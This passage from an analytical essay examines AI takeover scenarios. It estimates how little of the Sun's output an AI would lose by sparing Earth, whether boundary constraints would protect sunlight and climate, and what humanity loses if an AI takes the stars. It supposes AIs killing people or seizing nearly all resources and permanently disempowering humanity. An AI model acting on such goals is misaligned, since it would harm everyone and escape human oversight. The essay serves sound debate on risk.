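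An AI that cared about people would need little of the solar system's energy to keep them alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight either. The usual reason for hope is the law of comparative advantage, but it shows only that two countries can both do better by trading than by ignoring each other, even if one is worse at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. The more productive country might gain even more by taking the other's land, and an AI might get more out of $77 worth of sunlight than people could ever pay for it.

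*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares, adds that an AI can mine both Earth and the asteroids, and will take anything that yields more resources than collecting it uses. People still dig up iron ore on Earth even though the asteroid belt contains far more iron. Soares also expects that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that an indifferent AI would find it easier to kill them than to guard against this.

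The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the amounts matter. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks humanity would willingly spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well. An AI that cared about people even that little would spare them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about half, mainly because AIs might fight one another. An AI competing with others could lose most of its share by delaying a few days, even though the delay would barely reduce the total available to all of them.

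Soares answered that an AI with a slight concern for something like humans might replace us with an imitation it liked better. He also thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether. Another objection, from the LessWrong comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, is that an AI might care a little about people and still allocate nothing to them, because it always had a better use for its resources. A reply in the same discussion is that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

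Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At the rates worked out earlier, a year's delay loses less than three parts in ten billion of the reachable galaxies and their starlight. An AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare them if it was very impatient, was racing rivals, or never got round to such a small priority. It might also save people but little else, as in Redwood Research's example of an AI that boils the oceans while people live on in a shelter.

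Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more about the minds of AIs than about the size of the solar system. Both accept that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but neither thinks this alone would lead the AI to spare it. The AI would also need a motive, which a boundary constraint could supply.

### Whose sunlight it is

If an AI respects boundaries, what happens to Earth depends on whether the sunlight that falls on it already belongs to us. If it does, the AI may not take it, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault may not take $77 out of your wallet, even if he would hardly notice the difference. Otherwise, the AI may keep the sunlight for itself, as Arnault may refuse to give you $77.

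Critch's definition doesn't establish that blocking sunlight violates a human boundary, because light on its way from the Sun is still outside everyone's skin. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad writes that his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. Darkening the Earth would plainly do harm, so his purpose would cover it. But an AI would follow the formal rule rather than its purpose, so the rule has to mention sunlight or imply it.

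A theory of property could protect the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nozick's condition protects people from losing the free use of something they already use, and everyone uses daylight. Nobody uses the light that misses Earth, so an AI could take that. Existing law is less consistent about whether people have a right to sunlight. In England, a building's owner can acquire a right to the light through a window after twenty years. In 1959, a Florida court let a Miami Beach hotel build an extension that would shade its neighbour's swimming pool, because the neighbour had no right to the sunshine. An AI that applied the Florida ruling to space might conclude that it could block Earth's sunlight.

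Soares's point about mining both places also applies to unowned things on Earth. He notes that an AI could burn living things for energy and so expand a little sooner. A constraint to respect human boundaries would stop it from burning anyone's crops, but not most of the plankton in the open ocean, which nobody owns.

### A gap in the swarm

Suppose the rule does give people the sunlight that reaches Earth. If Earth has radius r and is a distance d from the Sun, it blocks a disc of area πr² out of a sphere of area 4πd². Its share is

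r²/4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is Yudkowsky's figure. An AI would lose only this much if its gap followed Earth around the Sun. If it preferred to keep a fixed path permanently clear, it would need a ring around the whole sky. A band of width 2r around a sphere of radius d has an area of 4πrd, so its share of the sphere is

r/d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

or about 94,000 times as much.

Both figures are for a Sun that is a single point, but the real Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Someone on Earth would see the whole Sun only if the gap looked at least as wide as the Sun. At Mercury's distance, this requires a gap with a radius of about 430,000 km instead of 2,500 km. The table shows the share of sunlight the AI would give up, with the same share of Arnault's fortune in brackets.

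| What the AI leaves clear | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real width, at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ($77) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ ($2.3 million) |
| A permanent ring | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ ($7.2 million) | 7.4 × 10⁻³ ($1.3 billion) |

Most of the light coming through the wider gap would miss Earth. The AI could catch much of it with more collectors further out, which would bring the loss back towards $77.

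A permanent ring would also be hard to keep clear, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. The AI would have to use the pressure of sunlight to hold its collectors out of that plane, or turn them edge-on at each crossing. A gap that follows Earth seems more practical, because each collector would only have to turn edge-on for a few hours whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun.

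Broken collectors would not turn, so the AI would have to keep removing them for as long as the swarm existed. It could also close the gap at any time. Even if it never did, Pettit would say that people lived at its mercy.

A swarm might also have no single owner. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that one could arise without central planning, from the growing energy demands of many independent groups. If a thousand owners each blocked a thousandth of Earth's light, none would visibly dim it alone. The constraint would have to limit the total light blocked, just as it would have to limit the total risk of impacts.

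### Waste heat

Leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough to protect Earth, because the rest of the swarm would radiate heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a swarm must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends that energy out of the system in another form, such as radio waves. Almost as much energy as before would therefore flow outwards past Earth, now as infrared. With the sunlight through the gap added to this, Earth would receive nearly twice as much energy as it does today.

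Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it but would absorb nearly all of the infrared, so it would take in about 2.4 times (1.7/0.7) as much energy as it does now. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy absorbed, so a rough calculation puts the new average surface temperature at about 360 kelvin, or roughly 86 °C, up from 288 kelvin. Changes in the atmosphere would probably raise it further.

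The trouble would begin long before the swarm was complete. By the same reasoning, a swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would add about 3.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. From that point, the swarm would have to double fewer than seven times to be complete.

Soares expects the living world to freeze once an AI surrounds the Sun. If the AI left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the infrared it gave off would partly replace the missing sunlight, so whether the living world froze would depend on where the AI released its heat. Plants would die without light even if Earth stayed warm.

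Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but they would radiate heat back at us. Peters (2025) studied a swarm of solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees. Peters found a partial version that would warm it by less than 3 degrees. This version would orbit at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine, and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. It would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, more than fifty times the mass of the asteroid belt.

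An AI might prefer wide orbits for its own reasons, since cooler machines need more surface area to radiate the same heat. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, factories working at 255 kelvin would need the outward surface of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit to radiate the Sun's output. The standard formula for thermal radiation gives nearly six times that area, so a single sphere would have a radius of about 2.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun and would enclose Earth.

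Heat could therefore make sparing Earth take a much larger share of the Sun's energy than Yudkowsky's $77 comparison implies. If an AI had to stop at 4% of the Sun's output instead of the third that Armstrong and Sandberg expect it to use, it would give up almost nine-tenths of its energy. But it might be able to give up less by putting a mirror between Earth and the Sun. With the swarm at Mercury's distance, the mirror could reflect the swarm's heat away from Earth and let sunlight through a hole. If the mirror were 1.5 million km from Earth, it would need a radius of about 630,000 km, and its area would be only 0.003% of the swarm's. The AI would have to hold it in place against the pressure of light. An AI that owed people a habitable climate could probably spare the resources for this, but one that owed them only daylight would have no reason to build it.

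### Plenty for how many?

People who claim that enough will remain for latecomers often confuse abundance with non-rivalry. Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich but not a theorem. Space resources are abundant, but nearly all of them are rival, so they stay plentiful only while people and AIs together want less than there is.

The Sun's output is the clearest case, because whoever builds closest to the Sun shades everyone behind them. Latecomers could have as much room as they wanted further out and still get no sunlight.

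People could live on the AI's waste heat to some extent. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that widely spaced Dyson spheres that run on one another's waste heat offer some benefit for activities such as keeping living things alive, but none for computers that already use the least energy physics allows.

Asteroids are rival goods too, and some are better than others. Ceres contains more than a third of the asteroid belt's mass, and the first miner can choose the bodies that are easiest to reach and richest in water or metal. The 300,000 tonnes left for each person might then be the worst rock in the belt. That matters if Locke was right that anyone who takes unowned resources must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

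How long the remainder lasts depends on how fast people's needs grow. The table starts from humanity's present energy use and assumes that people can turn all the light into useful power.

| What people can use | Multiple of present use | Time until they need all of it, growing 2% a year | Time if their use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 9,700 | 460 years | 13 years |
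| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 21 billion | 1,200 years | 34 years |
| All of the Sun's output | 21 trillion | 1,550 years | 44 years |

If the AI took 99.9% of the Sun's output, scarcity would arrive about 350 years sooner at ordinary growth, or ten years sooner at one doubling a year. A defender of abundance can fairly say that 1,200 years is a long time. People who wanted only a comfortable life might never reach the limit. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future as likely, with people surviving and living as well as fairly meagre resources allow, but holding only a tiny part of the cosmic endowment.

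These figures also assume that the AI stops at 99.9%. It would have no obvious reason to leave the last 0.1%, and if its holdings were still doubling, it could take the rest in a small fraction of the next doubling period. The remainder would be safe only if something other than abundance protected it, such as a reserve that the AI had agreed to respect.

### How long distant galaxies would stay open

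About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, more than two for every person alive. An AI that sent probes to all of them would not occupy any until the probes arrived, which would take at least 2.5 million years for Andromeda. Until then, people could get there first by sending faster probes.

The time they have to do this is limited, because nothing travels faster than light. If a galaxy is d light-years away and the AI's probe travels at a share v of the speed of light, then a rival has at most

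d(1/v − 1)

years after the AI's launch to send something that could overtake it. The table ignores the expansion of space.

| Speed of the AI's probes (share of light speed) | Time to overtake on the way to Andromeda | Time for a galaxy a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 million years | 1 billion years |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 million years |
| 99.99% | 250 years | 100,000 years |
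| 99.9999% | 2.5 years | 1,000 years |

People could wait longer than human beings have existed and still reach Andromeda before an AI's slow probes, but they would have to launch almost at once to beat the fastest ones. An AI that expected competition would have a reason to build fast probes, so galaxies would stay unclaimed longest if nobody else was trying to reach them.

People would also need enough power to launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes at most six hours with a complete swarm. With a thousandth of the Sun's output, it would take 250 days. With only the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would take up to 1.5 million years, even if people used all of it. Whether latecomers can still reach distant galaxies therefore depends on who gets the Sun's output.

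The claim about Earth is easier to secure than the one about latecomers. It holds as long as the AI keeps its constraint and the constraint covers daylight and heat as well as bodies and property. The claim about latecomers holds for centuries, and perhaps indefinitely for people who want little, but only if someone reserves a share for them. A thousandth of the Sun's output would probably be enough to let them live comfortably and keep the galaxies within their reach for a long time. People would have to secure that share before the AI had filled the space around the Sun.

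## What humanity would lose if the rest were taken

Suppose an AI never breaks its boundary constraint and shields Earth from the heat of its machines, so that everyone there stays safe and grows rich. It also takes the asteroids, nearly all of the Sun's light and every galaxy its probes can reach. This avoids one of Carlsmith's worries about AIs, that they will kill and steal, but his other worry, that an AI's values will steer civilisation towards a future worth almost nothing, might still come true.

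Carlsmith's imagined sect of law-abiding humans who like paperclips shows how hard it is to say where such a future went wrong. While the sect is small, its members just have an odd hobby. A liberal society lets them stack boxes of paperclips in their backyards, as it lets other people collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what others do within a space that is properly theirs. Even when the sect grows to outweigh everyone else, its members never do anything they weren't entitled to do when they were few.

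Carlsmith thinks the result would be a catastrophic waste, even though the galaxies never belonged to us. If nobody is killed or robbed, the dispute is only about land use, but he doesn't consider such disputes minor. Many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land, even when nobody stole it from them.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that ends intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If the AI never gives up the stars, the loss is permanent. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether the loss is drastic and on whose potential counts.

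An AI built on Earth is, in a broad sense, intelligent life from Earth, so by Bostrom's definition it might not be a catastrophe if the AI took the stars and did something desirable with them. Ord's definition of "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we create, which could lead to the same conclusion. An AI that used the stars to make paperclips would fail both tests.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a near-term catastrophe. But he defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value, and according to a note in the series, a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs found the right moral view and acted on it. This suggests that disempowerment is a catastrophe because of its probable consequences, which depend on what the AI does with the stars.

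### Is disempowerment the default?

Some people who write about AI expect humanity to survive with a tiny share of the universe and no way of getting more. One of them estimates about a 20% chance of extinction and about a 2% chance that humanity captures a significant part of the cosmic endowment, which leaves a chance of more than three-quarters for permanent disempowerment.

On this argument, AIs that learn from human writing may come to care about humanity a little, perhaps as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Keeping people alive and well would take so few resources that a little care could be enough. The AI would also have no use for people, so it would have no reason to treat them as farmers treat hens. But a little care would not lead it to give up half the stars. People would live well on an allowance of resources that they could never increase.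 None of them could grow into a mind as large as the AI's, and when energy ran short in the far future, the size of their allowance would limit how long they lasted.

An AI with a working boundary constraint would leave people alive even if it didn't care about them, but the constraint gives it no reason to leave them anything they don't already own.

One critic objects that this outcome is fragile, because people would die if the AI cared slightly less and would share power with it if it cared slightly more. But if survival takes a billionth of the resources and a real share of power takes a tenth, the AI's care could vary by a factor of a hundred million without changing the outcome. The range would be much narrower early on, when sparing Earth might slow the AI down. Another critic argues that an AI that learned from human writing might not care even a little, since people have treated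 weaker peoples and other species badly. That objection is weaker if the AI's constraint to respect human boundaries works.

### How much a small share is worth

How bad the loss would be depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, so two galaxies full of happy people are twice as good as one. On other views, each addition is worth less than the one before. On a logarithmic view, for example, every tenfold increase in power adds the same amount of value.

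Let R be the power that humanity keeps, Rₘₐₓ the output of all the galaxies within reach (4 × 10⁴⁶ watts) and R₀ the amount humanity uses now (1.2 × 10¹³ watts, by Ord's estimate). If having everything scores 1, then

linear value = R/Rₘₐₓ

logarithmic value = log(R/R₀) / log(Rₘₐₓ/R₀)

Suppose humanity keeps one billionth of everything within reach, which is about as much power as all the stars of the Milky Way give off. If value is proportional to resources, humanity keeps one billionth of the possible value. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, humanity keeps 73% and loses only about a quarter. This is because the Milky Way gives off 3.3 × 10²⁴ times as much power as humanity uses now, and the base-10 logarithm of that number is 24.5, compared with 33.5 for everything within reach.

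| What humanity keeps | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.40 |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | 0.73 |
| Everything within reach | 1 | 1 |

People who keep only Earth lose most of the value on both views. The logarithmic score depends on where the scale starts. This one starts at today's energy use, so life at that level scores zero, which seems harsh. If the scale started at a thousandth of today's use, Earth would score 0.20 instead of 0.13.

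Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, counts galaxies rather than starlight, so it gives an ideal society in the Milky Way a linear score of one 20-billionth. If value doesn't grow linearly, Moorhouse and MacAskill find a ceiling on value more plausible than views like the logarithmic one. If the sunlight reaching Earth brought people 99% of the way to that ceiling, losing every other star would lower the score by only 0.01. Many people probably feel something like this, since an empty Andromeda doesn't seem to make their lives any less good.

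But Forethought argues that a ceiling rarely makes a good future easy to reach. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over that small range, a smooth curve is almost straight, so in practice the view is close to linear. If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, a small civilisation might get near it, but anyone who holds this view must then decide how to combine good things with bad.

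Suppose good and bad each have a ceiling of 1, and x units of either count as x/(1 + x). A society on Earth with 99 units of good and 0.01 of bad scores 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. A civilisation a billion times larger, with the same proportions, nearly reaches both ceilings and scores about zero. On this view, humanity might be better off confined to Earth. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying a single low ceiling, both societies score close to 1. A very good future is then much easier to reach, but Forethought considers this only a small part of the range of possible views, with serious problems of its own.

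People on Earth could be very happy even if the future had a tiny linear score. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such a future as barren or hollow. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Most of the loss would be good lives that nobody ever gets to live.

### Earth for some and the stars for others

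People who value a good life on Earth and people who value scale may not have to fight over the universe. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives an example in which environmentalists control the Earth while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a larger version, in which people with common-sense values get the whole Milky Way.

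In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and rearranging the rest of the reachable cosmos to best serve some conception of moral value. They trace the idea partly to Bostrom, who suggested in 2014 keeping the Milky Way for people and turning nearly everything else into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

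*Stratified Utopia* (2025) explains the appeal with a 99/1 split. People who care about scale would get 99% of the cosmos, and people with everyday aims, such as raising children and seeing friends, would get 1%. For each group, its share would be 99% as good as having everything. If each group started with half, the everyday group could sell nearly all of its half and hardly miss it.

The essay gives such an outcome a chance of only about 5%. The groups would need to have comparable influence and still want different things when they divided the cosmos, and their agreement would have to last. Giving Earth to one group for a million years and then to another would be worse than a permanent boundary in space, because the residents would eventually have to give up Earth.

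An AI that respected boundaries and took everything else would divide territory in nearly the same way as the bargain. People who wanted only Earth would get what the bargain offers them, but those who wanted the stars would get nothing, because the AI would have taken their share without compensating anyone.

Trading with the AI might not help people much. Forethought explains that groups usually gain little from trade when the value each gets grows linearly with its resources, because each wants as many resources as possible for its own purpose. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods, for example, would each want the resources for their own god. Both sides could gain more if one use of the stars served them both. If an AI wanted as much mathematics as possible and people wanted happy minds, minds that enjoyed mathematics might satisfy both, but it is hard to think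 of a similar overlap with an AI that wanted paperclips.

### Who would refuse

Someone who wants the best possible use of all matter would want to rearrange Earth too. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this view and admit that they can't definitively reject it. Some environmentalists would object to changing even the rest of the cosmos, because they value planets and stars in their natural state. Baum and Owe doubt that this value outweighs what people could create by changing most of the cosmos.

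Later generations might also object, because under Baum and Owe's plan life from Earth could not spread beyond the preserved region. An environmentalist's granddaughter who wanted to settle another galaxy would find that her family had given up the chance before she was born. The parties could reduce this problem by letting people move between the regions and reserving some stars for those who leave Earth.

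The sale might not be fair even among people alive now. One objector compares buying up the stars to buying every river and reservoir from villagers who don't know a drought is coming. A defender replies that the villagers are missing a fact, whereas people with no interest in distant galaxies may understand the facts. This reply works only if those people would still be uninterested after thinking it through, and *Stratified Utopia* concedes that they might become interested.

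A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* doubts that the people who care about scale would agree with each other. In the outermost regions of space that the essay describes, matter might serve an abstract ideal without containing anyone who can be happy or suffer. The commenter expects many people would want happy beings there and refuse to give up so much of the universe to anything else.

### What the AI might do with the stars

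Another commenter, writing on Carlsmith's essay, complains that the paperclip example is designed to make alien values look worthless. If an AI made something it found magnificent, people might see some beauty in it without fully understanding it, as someone who would never collect stamps can admire a stamp collection.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. If we already share the world with AIs that have moral standing, he thinks they should plausibly have some influence over the future, even if their values differ from ours. He is also unusually open to tolerating AIs that aren't conscious. But when choosing what to create with his own resources, he would give much more weight to consciousness, or to whatever matters about it.

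The loss also depends on what people would have done with the stars. MacAskill roughly expects that a future in which humanity survives will achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose people would have achieved 10%. If the AI achieves nothing, the loss is 10% of the best feasible value. If the AI achieves 4%, the loss is 6%, and if it achieves more than 10%, the result is better than if people had used the stars.

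That last possibility seems unlikely for an AI that isn't trying to do good. Forethought argues that the best uses of resources probably create far more value than almost any others, so an AI with unrelated aims would be unlikely to find them by accident. People who use their galaxies for other purposes would also be unlikely to find them.

### The case for leaving space empty

Some people would regard human settlement of the stars as a catastrophe too. Forethought notes that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Carlsmith expects it will become possible to create suffering minds on a personal computer, and someone with a galaxy could create vastly more of them.

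The amount of suffering that would make settlement worse than empty space depends on how heavily one weighs suffering. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. If each unit of resources produces either good or bad things, equally intense, settlement does more harm than good once more than 20% of resources go to bad things at the lower weight, or about 9% at the higher one. MacAskill expects missed opportunities for good to be a more common failure than the creation of bad things.

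Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might therefore prefer an AI that fills the galaxies with lifeless paperclips to human settlers who bring suffering. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering may do better by trading with others than by fighting for total control. They might, for example, accept settlement in return for a ban on creating minds that suffer.

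Not all environmentalists want space left empty. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes an environmental case for expanding into space, as a way to continue the story of life on Earth. If an AI covered the planets of other stars with factories, both Owe and environmentalists who want those planets left alone would have reason to object.

### Dividing the galaxies too early

People could also lose the future's value by dividing the stars among themselves too soon. Forethought expects early settlers to capture essentially all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever have. If each galaxy goes to whoever reaches it first, a few people may end up with most of them. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many galaxies may go to people who have no use for them or waste them.

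Even a million well-meaning owners could produce a poor result. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something that everyone values. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulations are worth 1 to their owner and nothing to anyone else, while the alternative is worth 0.001 to every person. Each owner does better by choosing the simulations, whatever the others do, so they all choose them and get 1 each. If they all chose the alternative, they would get 1,000 each. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would help to distribute power widely and make it easier for people to coordinate on choices like this.

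MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision of the future today would be a great mistake. He would prefer what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. An AI that took the galaxies would end that possibility for almost everything beyond Earth. People would lose both what they would have done with the stars and the chance to learn how to use them better. Even permanently dividing all the galaxies among humans next year could take away much of that chance.

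Some critics think nobody should own a galaxy. Full ownership includes the power to keep others out, which lets an owner hide what goes on inside, such as the torture of digital minds. These critics would prefer limited rights to use a galaxy, subject to inspections that check for suffering and reveal little else. Many countries already limit the ownership of animals in a somewhat similar way, by forbidding owners to torture them.

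If these critics are right, humanity has no ownership to lose, and the AI's exclusive control would be wrong no matter whose values it served. Inspections would work only if the AI cooperated or people could force it to. A constraint that protected the AI's property from intrusion might even forbid other AIs from inspecting it.

### What people may do about it

People would have a strong reason to stop an AI that was about to take the galaxies to make paperclips, but not necessarily a right to attack it. Carlsmith distinguishes between defending your own boundaries, competing while everyone's boundaries are secure, and becoming an aggressor to get what you prefer. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you if there is no other way to survive, but you may not run over five people in the road on your way to hospital, even if you will die without treatment. An AI that mines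 an empty asteroid is more like the people in the road than the intruders.

One could argue that the AI is an aggressor. If everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, it crossed a boundary by taking them, and force against it might count as defence. People might also refuse to live under the unchecked power that its wealth would give it. But countries don't normally gain a right to attack a neighbour just because it is becoming stronger.

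When the stakes are this large, a linear view that considers only outcomes could recommend a war that would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose war would give humanity a 1% chance of winning half the endowment and a 99% chance of losing Earth and everyone on it. On the linear view, war has an expected value of 0.005 and peace on Earth is worth 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so war looks better by a factor of 10²⁷. On the logarithmic scale, if extinction counts as zero, war scores about 0.01 and peace 0.13, so peace looks better.

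Carlsmith warns that a softer rule can lead to a similar result. Some moral theories allow people to break a prohibition only if enough is at stake, but if whole galaxies are at stake, that condition may nearly always be met. An AI could use the same reasoning to justify attacking us. The more differences in values we accept as grounds for violence, the more violence we should expect. Carlsmith also observes that humans create the AIs, often without enough care and for motives that aren't always admirable, which makes it harder to claim that we are their innocent victims.

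Competing with the AI raises no such problem. People may build their own industry in space, send their own probes, and bargain with the AI, as long as they leave its property alone. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial stages at which humans and AIs are close enough in power for both to benefit from cooperating, and he is especially interested in arrangements that would give AIs a reason to join a fair project. Commenters on his essay suggest that two AIs could make their promises to each other more reliable by jointly building a third AI to carry out the deal and gradually handing their resources over to it. Taxing the AI to help others falls between bargaining and force, and Carlsmith leaves open when a tax on rich paperclip-makers would be fair.

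During the launch phase, people can also refuse to help. A company that won't sell the AI a rocket violates nobody's boundary, and a developer may decline to build an AI whose goal is to acquire the galaxies. Neither needs to show that the AI would wrong anyone. People who let the AI leave without conditions would have to compete with it after giving it a large head start.
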